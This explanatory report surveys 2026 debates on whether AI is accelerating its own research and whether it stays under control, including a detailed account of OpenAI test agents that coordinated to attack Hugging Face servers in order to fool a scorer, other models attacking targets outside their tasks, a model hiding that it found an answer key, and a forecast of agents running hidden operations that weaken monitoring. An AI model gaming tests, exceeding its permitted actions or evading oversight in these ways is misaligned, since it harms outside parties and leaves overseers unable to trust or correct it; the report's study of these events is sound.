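Both teams want more alignment research, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and government experts who can follow the technology. They would keep current AI from controlling nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. They generally welcome the spread of AI through the economy, and they want governments to watch for any company secretly using AI to improve AI very rapidly. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures both sides supported. In September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors.

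The two teams still disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about real work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while *AI 2027* argues that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat alignment as one safeguard among several, while *AI 2027* argues that it is essential for strong AGI because the other safeguards will probably fail. If strong AGI does arrive within the decade, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful.

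## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Much of that gap comes from disagreement about recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up AI research. If this effect is strong, progress will be faster than past rates suggest, and a time horizon that now doubles every four months will soon double faster.

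LLM skeptics and those who see AI as a normal technology both expect AI to do little to speed up its own development. LLM skeptics think AGI needs new ideas and doubt that language models can supply them. Those who hold the normal-technology view think that in AI research, as in other jobs, speeding up some steps leaves the others as bottlenecks.

The term "recursive self-improvement" causes confusion. In a July note, METR (2026) found that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for AI that improves itself with no human help. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no staff or chips. Amodei can therefore be right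 that AI has begun to speed up its own development even if self-sustaining acceleration hasn't started.

### The simplest model

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and the number of chips stays fixed. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles too. Let *r* be the number of doublings in efficiency that each doubling of research effort produces. Ideas get harder to find, so achieving the next doubling as quickly as the last takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort. The company has only twice as much. Each doubling therefore multiplies the growth rate by

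2 / 2^(1/*r*) = 2^(1 − 1/*r*)

Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

| *r* | Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | about 11% shorter than the last | 6.3 years |
| 1 | the same as the last | 10 years |
| 0.7 | about 35% longer than the last | 53 years |

At *r* = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years, so the model must fail at some point. One reason is that it sets no minimum time for a company to turn an improvement into a better AI researcher. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth can run away to infinity in a finite time only if the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. If training and testing a new model always took a month, progress could still be very fast, but it could not run away in this sense.

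The model also assumes that *r* stays constant, that twice as many AI researchers make discoveries twice as fast, and that they need no extra chips for their experiments. All three assumptions probably favor an explosion. The assumption that hardware stays fixed has the opposite effect, because the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI also earns money that companies can spend on more chips. So even if *r* is 0.7, AI progress might not slow as much as the table shows.

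Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *r* is about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. But the estimates of efficiency growth they collect vary widely. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year while inputs tripled, *r* would be about 0.83. If it grew tenfold, *r* would be about 2.1. We therefore cannot tell from these data whether a fully automated research effort would speed up or slow down.

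### How strong the loop is now

AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability. If *r* is 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

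The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider this very likely an overestimate. Even a true fourfold gain over 16 points would be only about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, short of the 100% the loop needs.

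But the 9% is an average, and recent models may have raised productivity more than earlier ones. If the first 11 points doubled productivity and the last five doubled it again, the gain over those five would be about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### Bottlenecks

If AI speeds up only some parts of research, the other parts limit the overall gain. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster. Research as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

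1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to predict how much a faster component will speed up a whole machine. If coding takes 30% of research time, making it instantaneous speeds up research by a factor of only 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Coding would have to take at least half of researchers' time for instant coding to double their pace.

Amdahl's law helps reconcile two of Anthropic's reports. The company says Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, yet it has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its AI progress. If coding took 30% of research time and Claude cut that time by 80%, research would go only about 1.32 times as fast. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because there is much more code to review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

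But the assumption that research always needs code in the same proportion cannot explain all of Anthropic's figures. The company also says its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under that assumption, research that went 1.43 times as fast would produce only 1.43 times as much code. Either the new code is longer or less useful than the old, or researchers have moved to projects that need more of it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that a line of code was as valuable as before, and every economic model he tried then implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him.

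Experiments are another bottleneck, because testing an idea takes chips as well as code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They also cite evidence that improvements in training methods have produced larger gains at the scale of frontier models than at small scale. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might discover better methods but be unable to benefit fully from them.

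Any speedup AI causes may also be temporary. A program that already runs at 50% of its maximum possible speed can only get twice as fast, no matter how capable the AI improving it is. Faster progress on tasks a computer can score might not carry over to tasks that depend on taste or experience of the world. An acceleration could therefore transform programming and mathematics well before it reached most other work.

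*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such bottlenecks "structural, not incidental" and argues that faster model development alone will not remove them. The argument is convincing for experiments that need scarce chips, but less so for code review, which AI could learn to do.

### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detailed evidence, and nearly all of it is self-reported. In September Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates its research tasks on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. That share was less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and it does none of the measured work entirely alone.

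Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that AI may judge AI's work poorly and that no standard method exists. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast research moves. If the 26% of work that Claude leads had once taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research would go 1.35 times as fast.

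On September 6 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

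OpenAI's researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they had more computing power too. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up with these figures. "Research intern" is therefore a fair description if it means a system that works under supervision, but the announcement does not show that AI can decide what to research.

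To test research judgment, Anthropic compared the decisions of its human researchers with those Claude would have made. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. This is evidence against the claim that models can only carry out other people's ideas, though Anthropic designed the test and reported the result itself.

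Estimates of AI's effect on Anthropic's research differ by more than a factor of two. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI helps as much as if everyone worked about 1.55 times as fast.

| Estimated speed-up | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 | Anthropic engineers, April 2026 | Survey; self-reported |
| More than 2, from coding agents alone | Kwa, July | Economic models using Anthropic's own count of merged code |
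| About 1.55 | Redwood Research | An outsider's guess |
| About 2 | METR, November | Anthropic's data, much of it redacted in the published report |

These figures do not all measure the same thing, because a researcher can become twice as productive without AI progress going twice as fast. By the index calculation above, Redwood Research's estimate would mean a gain of less than 3% per point, far below the 15% threshold. The METR estimate that helped change Kokotajlo's mind is higher than Redwood's, but Cunningham and colleagues' threshold depends on how much the speed-up grows with each new model, not on its level at one time.

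Staff surveys are weak evidence of whether AI is speeding up its own development. In a randomized trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had saved them time. METR (2026) also reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The reviewers said a staff survey in the report provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. They added that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

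### Tests from outside

Independent researchers can at least test whether AI does good research on its own. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have remembered the answers. But two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may be especially critical of other work on a question they have answered themselves.

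The result fits METR's finding that its staff had no use for any of the evaluations models designed. In both tests, the agents were weak at producing work that experienced researchers valued. If that persists, people will remain the bottleneck however fast the agents write code.

Naam doubts that the feedback loop shows up in results. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he interpreted OpenAI's record on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's October figures make that interpretation hard to defend for overall success, though his criticism holds up better for tasks that agents complete reliably. The economists he cites believe that growing investment explains much of the recent acceleration. If they are right, that part of the acceleration didn't require feedback from AI.

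The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily since late 2024, which also gives some support to his view, since a strong loop should have made it rise faster by now. But progress would also be steady if AI's help were just offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the converse point that progress can accelerate even while each further improvement takes more work. We therefore can't tell how strong the loop is from the pace of progress alone.

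### What would settle it

The best test would be a randomized experiment inside a frontier company. Some research teams would get the company's newest model, and others would get an older one that scores a few index points lower. All would have the same computing power, and the company would measure how much each team improved training efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues want trials of this kind. If a model 4.5 points better consistently doubled a team's efficiency gains, the loop would be near the threshold, provided that *r* is about 1. The company would have to repeat the test with each generation, since *From Grind to Grasp* counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if the gains continue from one system to the next.

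Routine disclosures would help too. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the computing power behind recent models and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labor. That share should rise if AI is replacing researchers, but it would also rise if companies ran bigger experiments.

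Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider forecasts of slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Whether Anthropic passes that threshold depends on what counts as automation. The share of its research that qualifies is 26% if AI has to lead the work, but over 90% if AI only has to collaborate.

Nobody outside the companies can run the decisive experiment, because it requires their unreleased models, chips and staff. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, described the existing evidence as insufficient and dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Outside evaluators could check Anthropic's data if they got the access it has promised them. Anthropic repeated that promise in September, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, but evaluators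 have so far received less than it promised, as thezvi complained.

Without such access, outsiders would have to wait for AI progress to keep accelerating after growth in chips and research staff had slowed. That would be strong evidence of a powerful feedback loop, but it would come only after the acceleration had begun.

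## Whether advanced AI will stay under human control

If AI speeds up its own development, people will have less time to correct a system that does something they did not want. How much that matters depends on what kind of thing an AI system is.

Some people see AI as a product that engineers design and fix when they find faults, as they do with cars. Narayanan and Kapoor, accelerationists and LeCun all expect people to stay in charge, and many AI ethicists blame companies rather than the machines for failures. Slowdown advocates and forecasters such as Kokotajlo think developers discover what a system can do and tends to do only after training it. Amodei accepts much of this second view.

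If AI is like other engineered products, investigators should be able to trace each failure to a cause, and repairs should last. But if developers discover how a model behaves only after building it, new models should keep showing behavior that nobody planned. Behavior that developers train away may return in another form, and failures should get more serious as models become more capable.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses podcast interviews to set out the reasoning of one proponent of each view. LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, in a "cat and mouse game". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to run without a bug for a century or more. LeCun's argument works only if people survive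 each failure and have time to respond. Yampolskiy's argument shows at most that nobody can guarantee safety forever, but safeguards can be worth having without a guarantee.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several of its models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and took some private data. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Most or all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

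The two main accounts came out on August 26, 2026. OpenAI wrote *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, and METR researchers Wijk and Cotra wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* with Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist.

On May 12, agents began leaving one another messages during training. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI made repairs and let the tests resume on July 7, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. The attack peaked on July 11. Hugging Face reported a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20.

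The agents were mainly looking for information that would help them fool the automatic scorer, though many people first assumed they wanted answers. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would reject any code obtained in the wrong way. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check how codes were obtained, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

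Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, but most attacked it anyway and a few refused. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

### An early loss of control

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, takes the Hugging Face attack as a sign that people could soon lose control of an AI company. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. In those earlier cases, single agents edited a test or opened an answer file. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents divided up the work, and some passed their notes to others before their own runs ended.

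Cotra thinks that within six months AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The agents could then bring newer models into the operation and weaken the monitoring meant to expose it. As people handed over more of their work to AI, the operation could gain control of the company.

OpenAI's slow response supports her view. Activity dropped sharply on July 12, a week before OpenAI's security alert, because many agents stopped at once, apparently when an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

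Other facts count against it. *On the Loose* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers, although the think tank calls the incident an early case of AI that has "gone rogue". Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, and a secret operation would depend on hiding. Cotra's 50% is a rough estimate, because nobody knows how many steps lie between cheating on a test and taking over a company.

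The economist Tyler Cowen found the limited damage from the Hugging Face incident reassuring. Scott Alexander objects in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that the first symptom of cancer may be only a mild cough. His analogy assumes that the danger will grow, which is the point in dispute. But he is right that one mild incident is poor evidence about later ones, especially since these agents were trying to get a test score and wider damage would not have helped them.

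### A failure of ordinary security

The law professor Kate Klonick thinks the agents got out because "someone left the door open". In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), she argues that OpenAI described its own negligence as proof of how powerful its models are. She wants laws on incident reporting, independent audits and liability, which people can support without believing that AI is about to go rogue. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes the ethicists' version of the argument in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She says OpenAI neglected "very basic engineering practices" and that talk of machines with intentions lets the company avoid responsibility.

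Much of OpenAI's account supports them. The company had left off safeguards it uses in public products, and it was not running its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

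But weak security explains only why the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, not why they did. Klonick was writing four weeks before the detailed reports, and OpenAI had closed one route in early July, but agents found another. A hundredfold reduction might also leave some risk when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, since it would reduce 700 attackers to seven. It is hard to say whether seven would have been enough for the attack. One agent's request for help started the main message exchange, but most of the others joined an attack that was already under way.

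The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988. A student released a program to measure the size of the early internet, and a mistake in his code disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Volunteers contained it, and within weeks Carnegie Mellon University had an emergency response team. People who see AI as an ordinary product expect its failures to follow a similar course. But building a wider network of such teams took until about 2005, and the essay concedes that nobody has that long this time. It takes the phrase "normal accident" from Charles Perrow, who thought society might need to redesign or abandon technologies prone to such accidents.

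### A system chasing a test score

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that the agents did what their training had taught them. In his view, misalignment was always going to look like this, because developers who reward models for completing tasks should expect them to pursue success in ways nobody intended.

This reading explains the most with the fewest assumptions. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced it. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. The agents had been trained to succeed and were given impossible tasks, in many cases with enough computing time to keep trying for days.

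The agents went beyond ExploitGym's instructions, which allowed them to use only the specified flaw. The pursuit of a score also doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. OpenAI thinks the agents began communicating because it trains models to work in teams, and the habit spread to agents meant to work alone. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that phrases such as "sacrificed themselves" make the agents sound too much like people. An agent that ends its run at another's request may simply be cooperating as it was trained to.

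This explanation partly supports both views of AI. OpenAI could trace the cheating to its training, and it now rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. But it recognized the danger of these habits only after the break-in.

### The rest of the 2026 record

Anthropic's models also broke into outside organizations, and CSET's *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control* (2026) cites a report that Meta's models escaped a controlled test. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran an early version of GPT-6.1 Astra in a simulation with some safeguards off. Astra attacked targets outside its task, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. OpenAI had already tightened security before its problems in September with a research model that reached the internet and with Astra.

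The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is partly evidence that advanced AI can be kept under control, since OpenAI caught the model overstepping its limits before the public had access to it. In its September system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model, Anthropic also judged the risk from misalignment to be low. The agents showed some restraint even during the attack. Before the reports came out, Alexander had asked whether they would have tricked Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way in. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first dropped it. However, agents also gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions, so they did not consistently avoid deceiving people.

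AI may also help people supervise AI. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 records of agents' activity, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and say they could not have covered them in time without it. The model made errors that they took a while to catch, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

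### What tests can show

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only because of the test. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, meaning it would do serious harm in real use. A safe model always passes the safety test, and an unsafe model that doesn't recognize the test passes 20% of the time. If an unsafe model never recognizes the test, a pass lowers the chance that the new model is unsafe from 10% to about 2%. But if an unsafe model has a 90% chance of recognizing the test and behaving well for that reason, it passes 92% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%.

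The agents in July wrote at length about how the scorer would judge them, so models clearly can take a test's design into account. But they guessed wrong, which suggests that a model can recognize a test without knowing how to pass it. Developers can get better evidence by looking inside the model. Astral Codex Ten describes a case in which Claude Mythos found the answer key to a test. Anthropic was trying out a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the tool's output included plans for hiding what the model had done.

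Bad behavior in tests can overstate the risk. Testers often remove safeguards, ask for hacking and allow far more computing time than a customer would pay for, to find out the most a model can do. A model may also attack a simulated target because it has recognized the simulation. The 29.2% figure for Astra is therefore not an estimate of how often the public version would attack someone. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more worrying, because the newer model went out of bounds more than four times as often. The attack on Hugging Face can't be dismissed as a model playing along with a test, because the servers were real.

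### What should change people's minds

The interpretations of the Hugging Face attack imply different results for tests that OpenAI or outside evaluators could run. The table draws on OpenAI's planned repairs, Alexander's questions and METR's proposals for investigating such incidents.

| Observation | Result that favors control | Result that favors loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained agents face impossible tasks, with safeguards off | They report the task as broken and stop | They cheat in new ways |
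| More capable models run with full safeguards | Attempts to break out stay rare | Attempts rise with each model |
| Another agent breaks out | The company's monitoring catches it quickly | An outsider notices first, or the agent has hidden its actions from people |
| A shutdown would prevent an agent from finishing its task | It lets the shutdown happen | It acts to keep running |

METR wants independent investigators to ask whether particular training caused the misbehavior, whether agents would have gone further, and whether the company's fixes address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI put these questions outside the scope of the August investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says critics also asked why the investigators had so little time and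 could not examine how the agents had moved through OpenAI's network. A shared scale, such as the one in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, would make later incidents easier to compare. That scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where the means of controlling AI have fundamentally failed.

Few people on either side have said in advance what would change their minds. Neither Klonick's article nor the essay on normal accidents identifies an incident that would count against its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's test is whether strong AGI arrives within a decade, which concerns how capable AI becomes, not whether people can control it. MIRI's researchers fear models much more capable than today's, so good behavior by current models need not reassure them.

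Cotra has at least given a date for her forecast, whose six months end in late February 2027. But she predicted only that agents would be *capable* of a hidden operation, and a successful one would be hard to detect. Evaluators could test her forecast by letting agents try to set up a hidden operation inside a sealed copy of a company's systems while a separate team tries to find it.

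## What studies of the disagreement have found

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people with opposing views of AI risk to work out what would change their minds. The exercise was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on the evidence that would persuade them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the participants' views barely changed over the two months.

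In the institute's earlier forecasting tournament, held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the case for worrying. The 2023 project therefore gave a smaller group more time and moderated their discussion.

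### Two months of argument

Eleven of the participants were "skeptics" who had put the chance of extinction below 1%, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The skeptics read essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarize that person's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

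They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or annual world output below $1 trillion.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
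| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence was partly due to events outside the project. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only weeks earlier. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it is unclear whether they moved toward the concerned group at all.

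Misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap, because the participants could summarize each other's arguments well. Personal conflict is generally minor in adversarial collaborations, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025), which surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of them. It also found that these projects took more effort at the start than ordinary collaborations. However, those scholars could design studies to test their competing predictions, while the forecasters in 2023 were arguing about the rest of the century.

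The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% does not measure how far apart experts are in general.

### How to score a crux

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them questions whose answers would be known by 2030. A good crux has a reasonably likely answer that would change someone's mind.

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. They think a certain question has a 30% chance of being answered "yes", and a "yes" would raise their belief to 32%. Their belief after a "no" is then fixed, because the two possible future beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the present one:

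0.3 × 32% + 0.7 × *x* = 20%

This gives *x* ≈ 15%. A "yes" would move the person by 12 points and a "no" by about 5, so the expected shift is

0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 5.1 ≈ 7 points

A more dramatic question might have a 1% chance of a "yes" that would raise the same person's belief to 90%. Its expected shift is only about 1.4 points, because the answer will almost certainly be "no", which would change the belief very little. Rosenberg and colleagues call such questions "red flags". Their measure, the "value of information", uses a different formula but also weighs each change in belief by its probability.

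A question that would change one person's belief may still not bring two people's beliefs closer. Suppose a second person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of a "yes" to the first question at only 5%, but would raise the chance of catastrophe to 10% if the answer were "yes". The first person then expects the second's belief to rise to about 3.4%, and the second expects the first's to fall to about 15.7%, so each expects the other to come closer. If they agreed on the chance of a "yes", neither would expect the other's belief to change on average, so neither could expect the gap to shrink.

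This helps explain why near-term questions had so little effect on the disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but disagreed about extinction. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried another way of finding informative questions, collecting 75 through interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. The organizers of the adversarial collaboration considered questions from that project as well as their own.

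### What the best question could settle

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. Concerned participants would be reassured by years of progress without one. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Several questions together might narrow the gap further, but the researchers concluded that the near-term questions they examined leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

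Most of these questions run until 2030, so it is too early to score the two sides on them. The attack on Hugging Face is relevant to the METR question, but the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. In the 2022 tournament, the experts predicted when AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad more accurately than the superforecasters did, but both groups' predictions were at least five years too late. The experts' smaller error on this question is weak evidence that they are right about extinction.

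The economic effects of AI over the next few years, and progress in many of its abilities, turned out to be poor cruxes, although the public debate spends much of its time on benchmark scores and revenue. The questions that mattered most to the concerned participants were about alignment research, while those that mattered most to the skeptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Both groups would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted peer's change of mind suggests new information, though deference to the group could also explain it.

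The forecasts were much closer on some long-term questions. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy, and the skeptics gave 30%. These answers suggest that many skeptics expect similar changes to happen more slowly. Nobody has a track record of forecasting over such periods, so the numbers are better evidence of how people think than of what will happen.

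Skeptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans reached their continents. Concerned participants also put more trust in arguments with several steps. Some skeptics were worried despite their low forecasts. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

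### Sorting the premises of podcast guests

Koçak and colleagues studied what people on opposite sides had already said in public, using episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast is a series of long interviews, many with scientists and technology executives. Two language models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, separately extracted guests' conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared their outputs with the source and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, each typically resting on four to seven premises of five types.

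For existential risk, the researchers paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions with each of 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs in which both conclusions came from the same guest. Of the remaining 9,182 pairs, 82% contradicted each other. The researchers then used the models to look for the premises on which each pair clashed, and to mark a clash as a "root" disagreement if it would remain after the others had been settled.

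| Type of premise | Example | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | AI systems will come to modify themselves | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Fact | No complex program has stayed free of bugs indefinitely | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | Human extinction is unacceptable | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | What it means to control an AI | about 4% | about 5.5% |

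(The figures for definitions are what remains after subtracting the others from 100%.)

The expected share is the share of clashes that would be about each type of premise if people disputed every type equally often. For example, if 40% of the premises in two opposing arguments are facts, 40% of the clashes should be about facts. Guests stated many facts but rarely contradicted one another about them. They clashed over forecasts more than twice as often as expected.

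This baseline may understate how much facts matter, because the models recorded a clash only when two guests made incompatible claims about the same thing. If one guest cites the safety record of aviation and another cites the extinction of the mammoth, neither has denied the other's fact, but they may disagree about which facts are relevant. A guest who spoke in 2018 can also be paired with one who spoke in 2026, so some of the recorded clashes between forecasts could reflect events in the eight years between them.

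Guests left part of their reasoning unstated in 76% of cases, and the models had to fill in the missing premises. Values were the type most often missing, so the low figure for values depends heavily on premises the models supplied. Two people reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196, but they checked only the extraction, which is easier than deciding whether two guests differ over a cause or a forecast. Fridman's interviews also lean toward science and technology, and guests who came to talk about politics or labor rights might have clashed over values more often.

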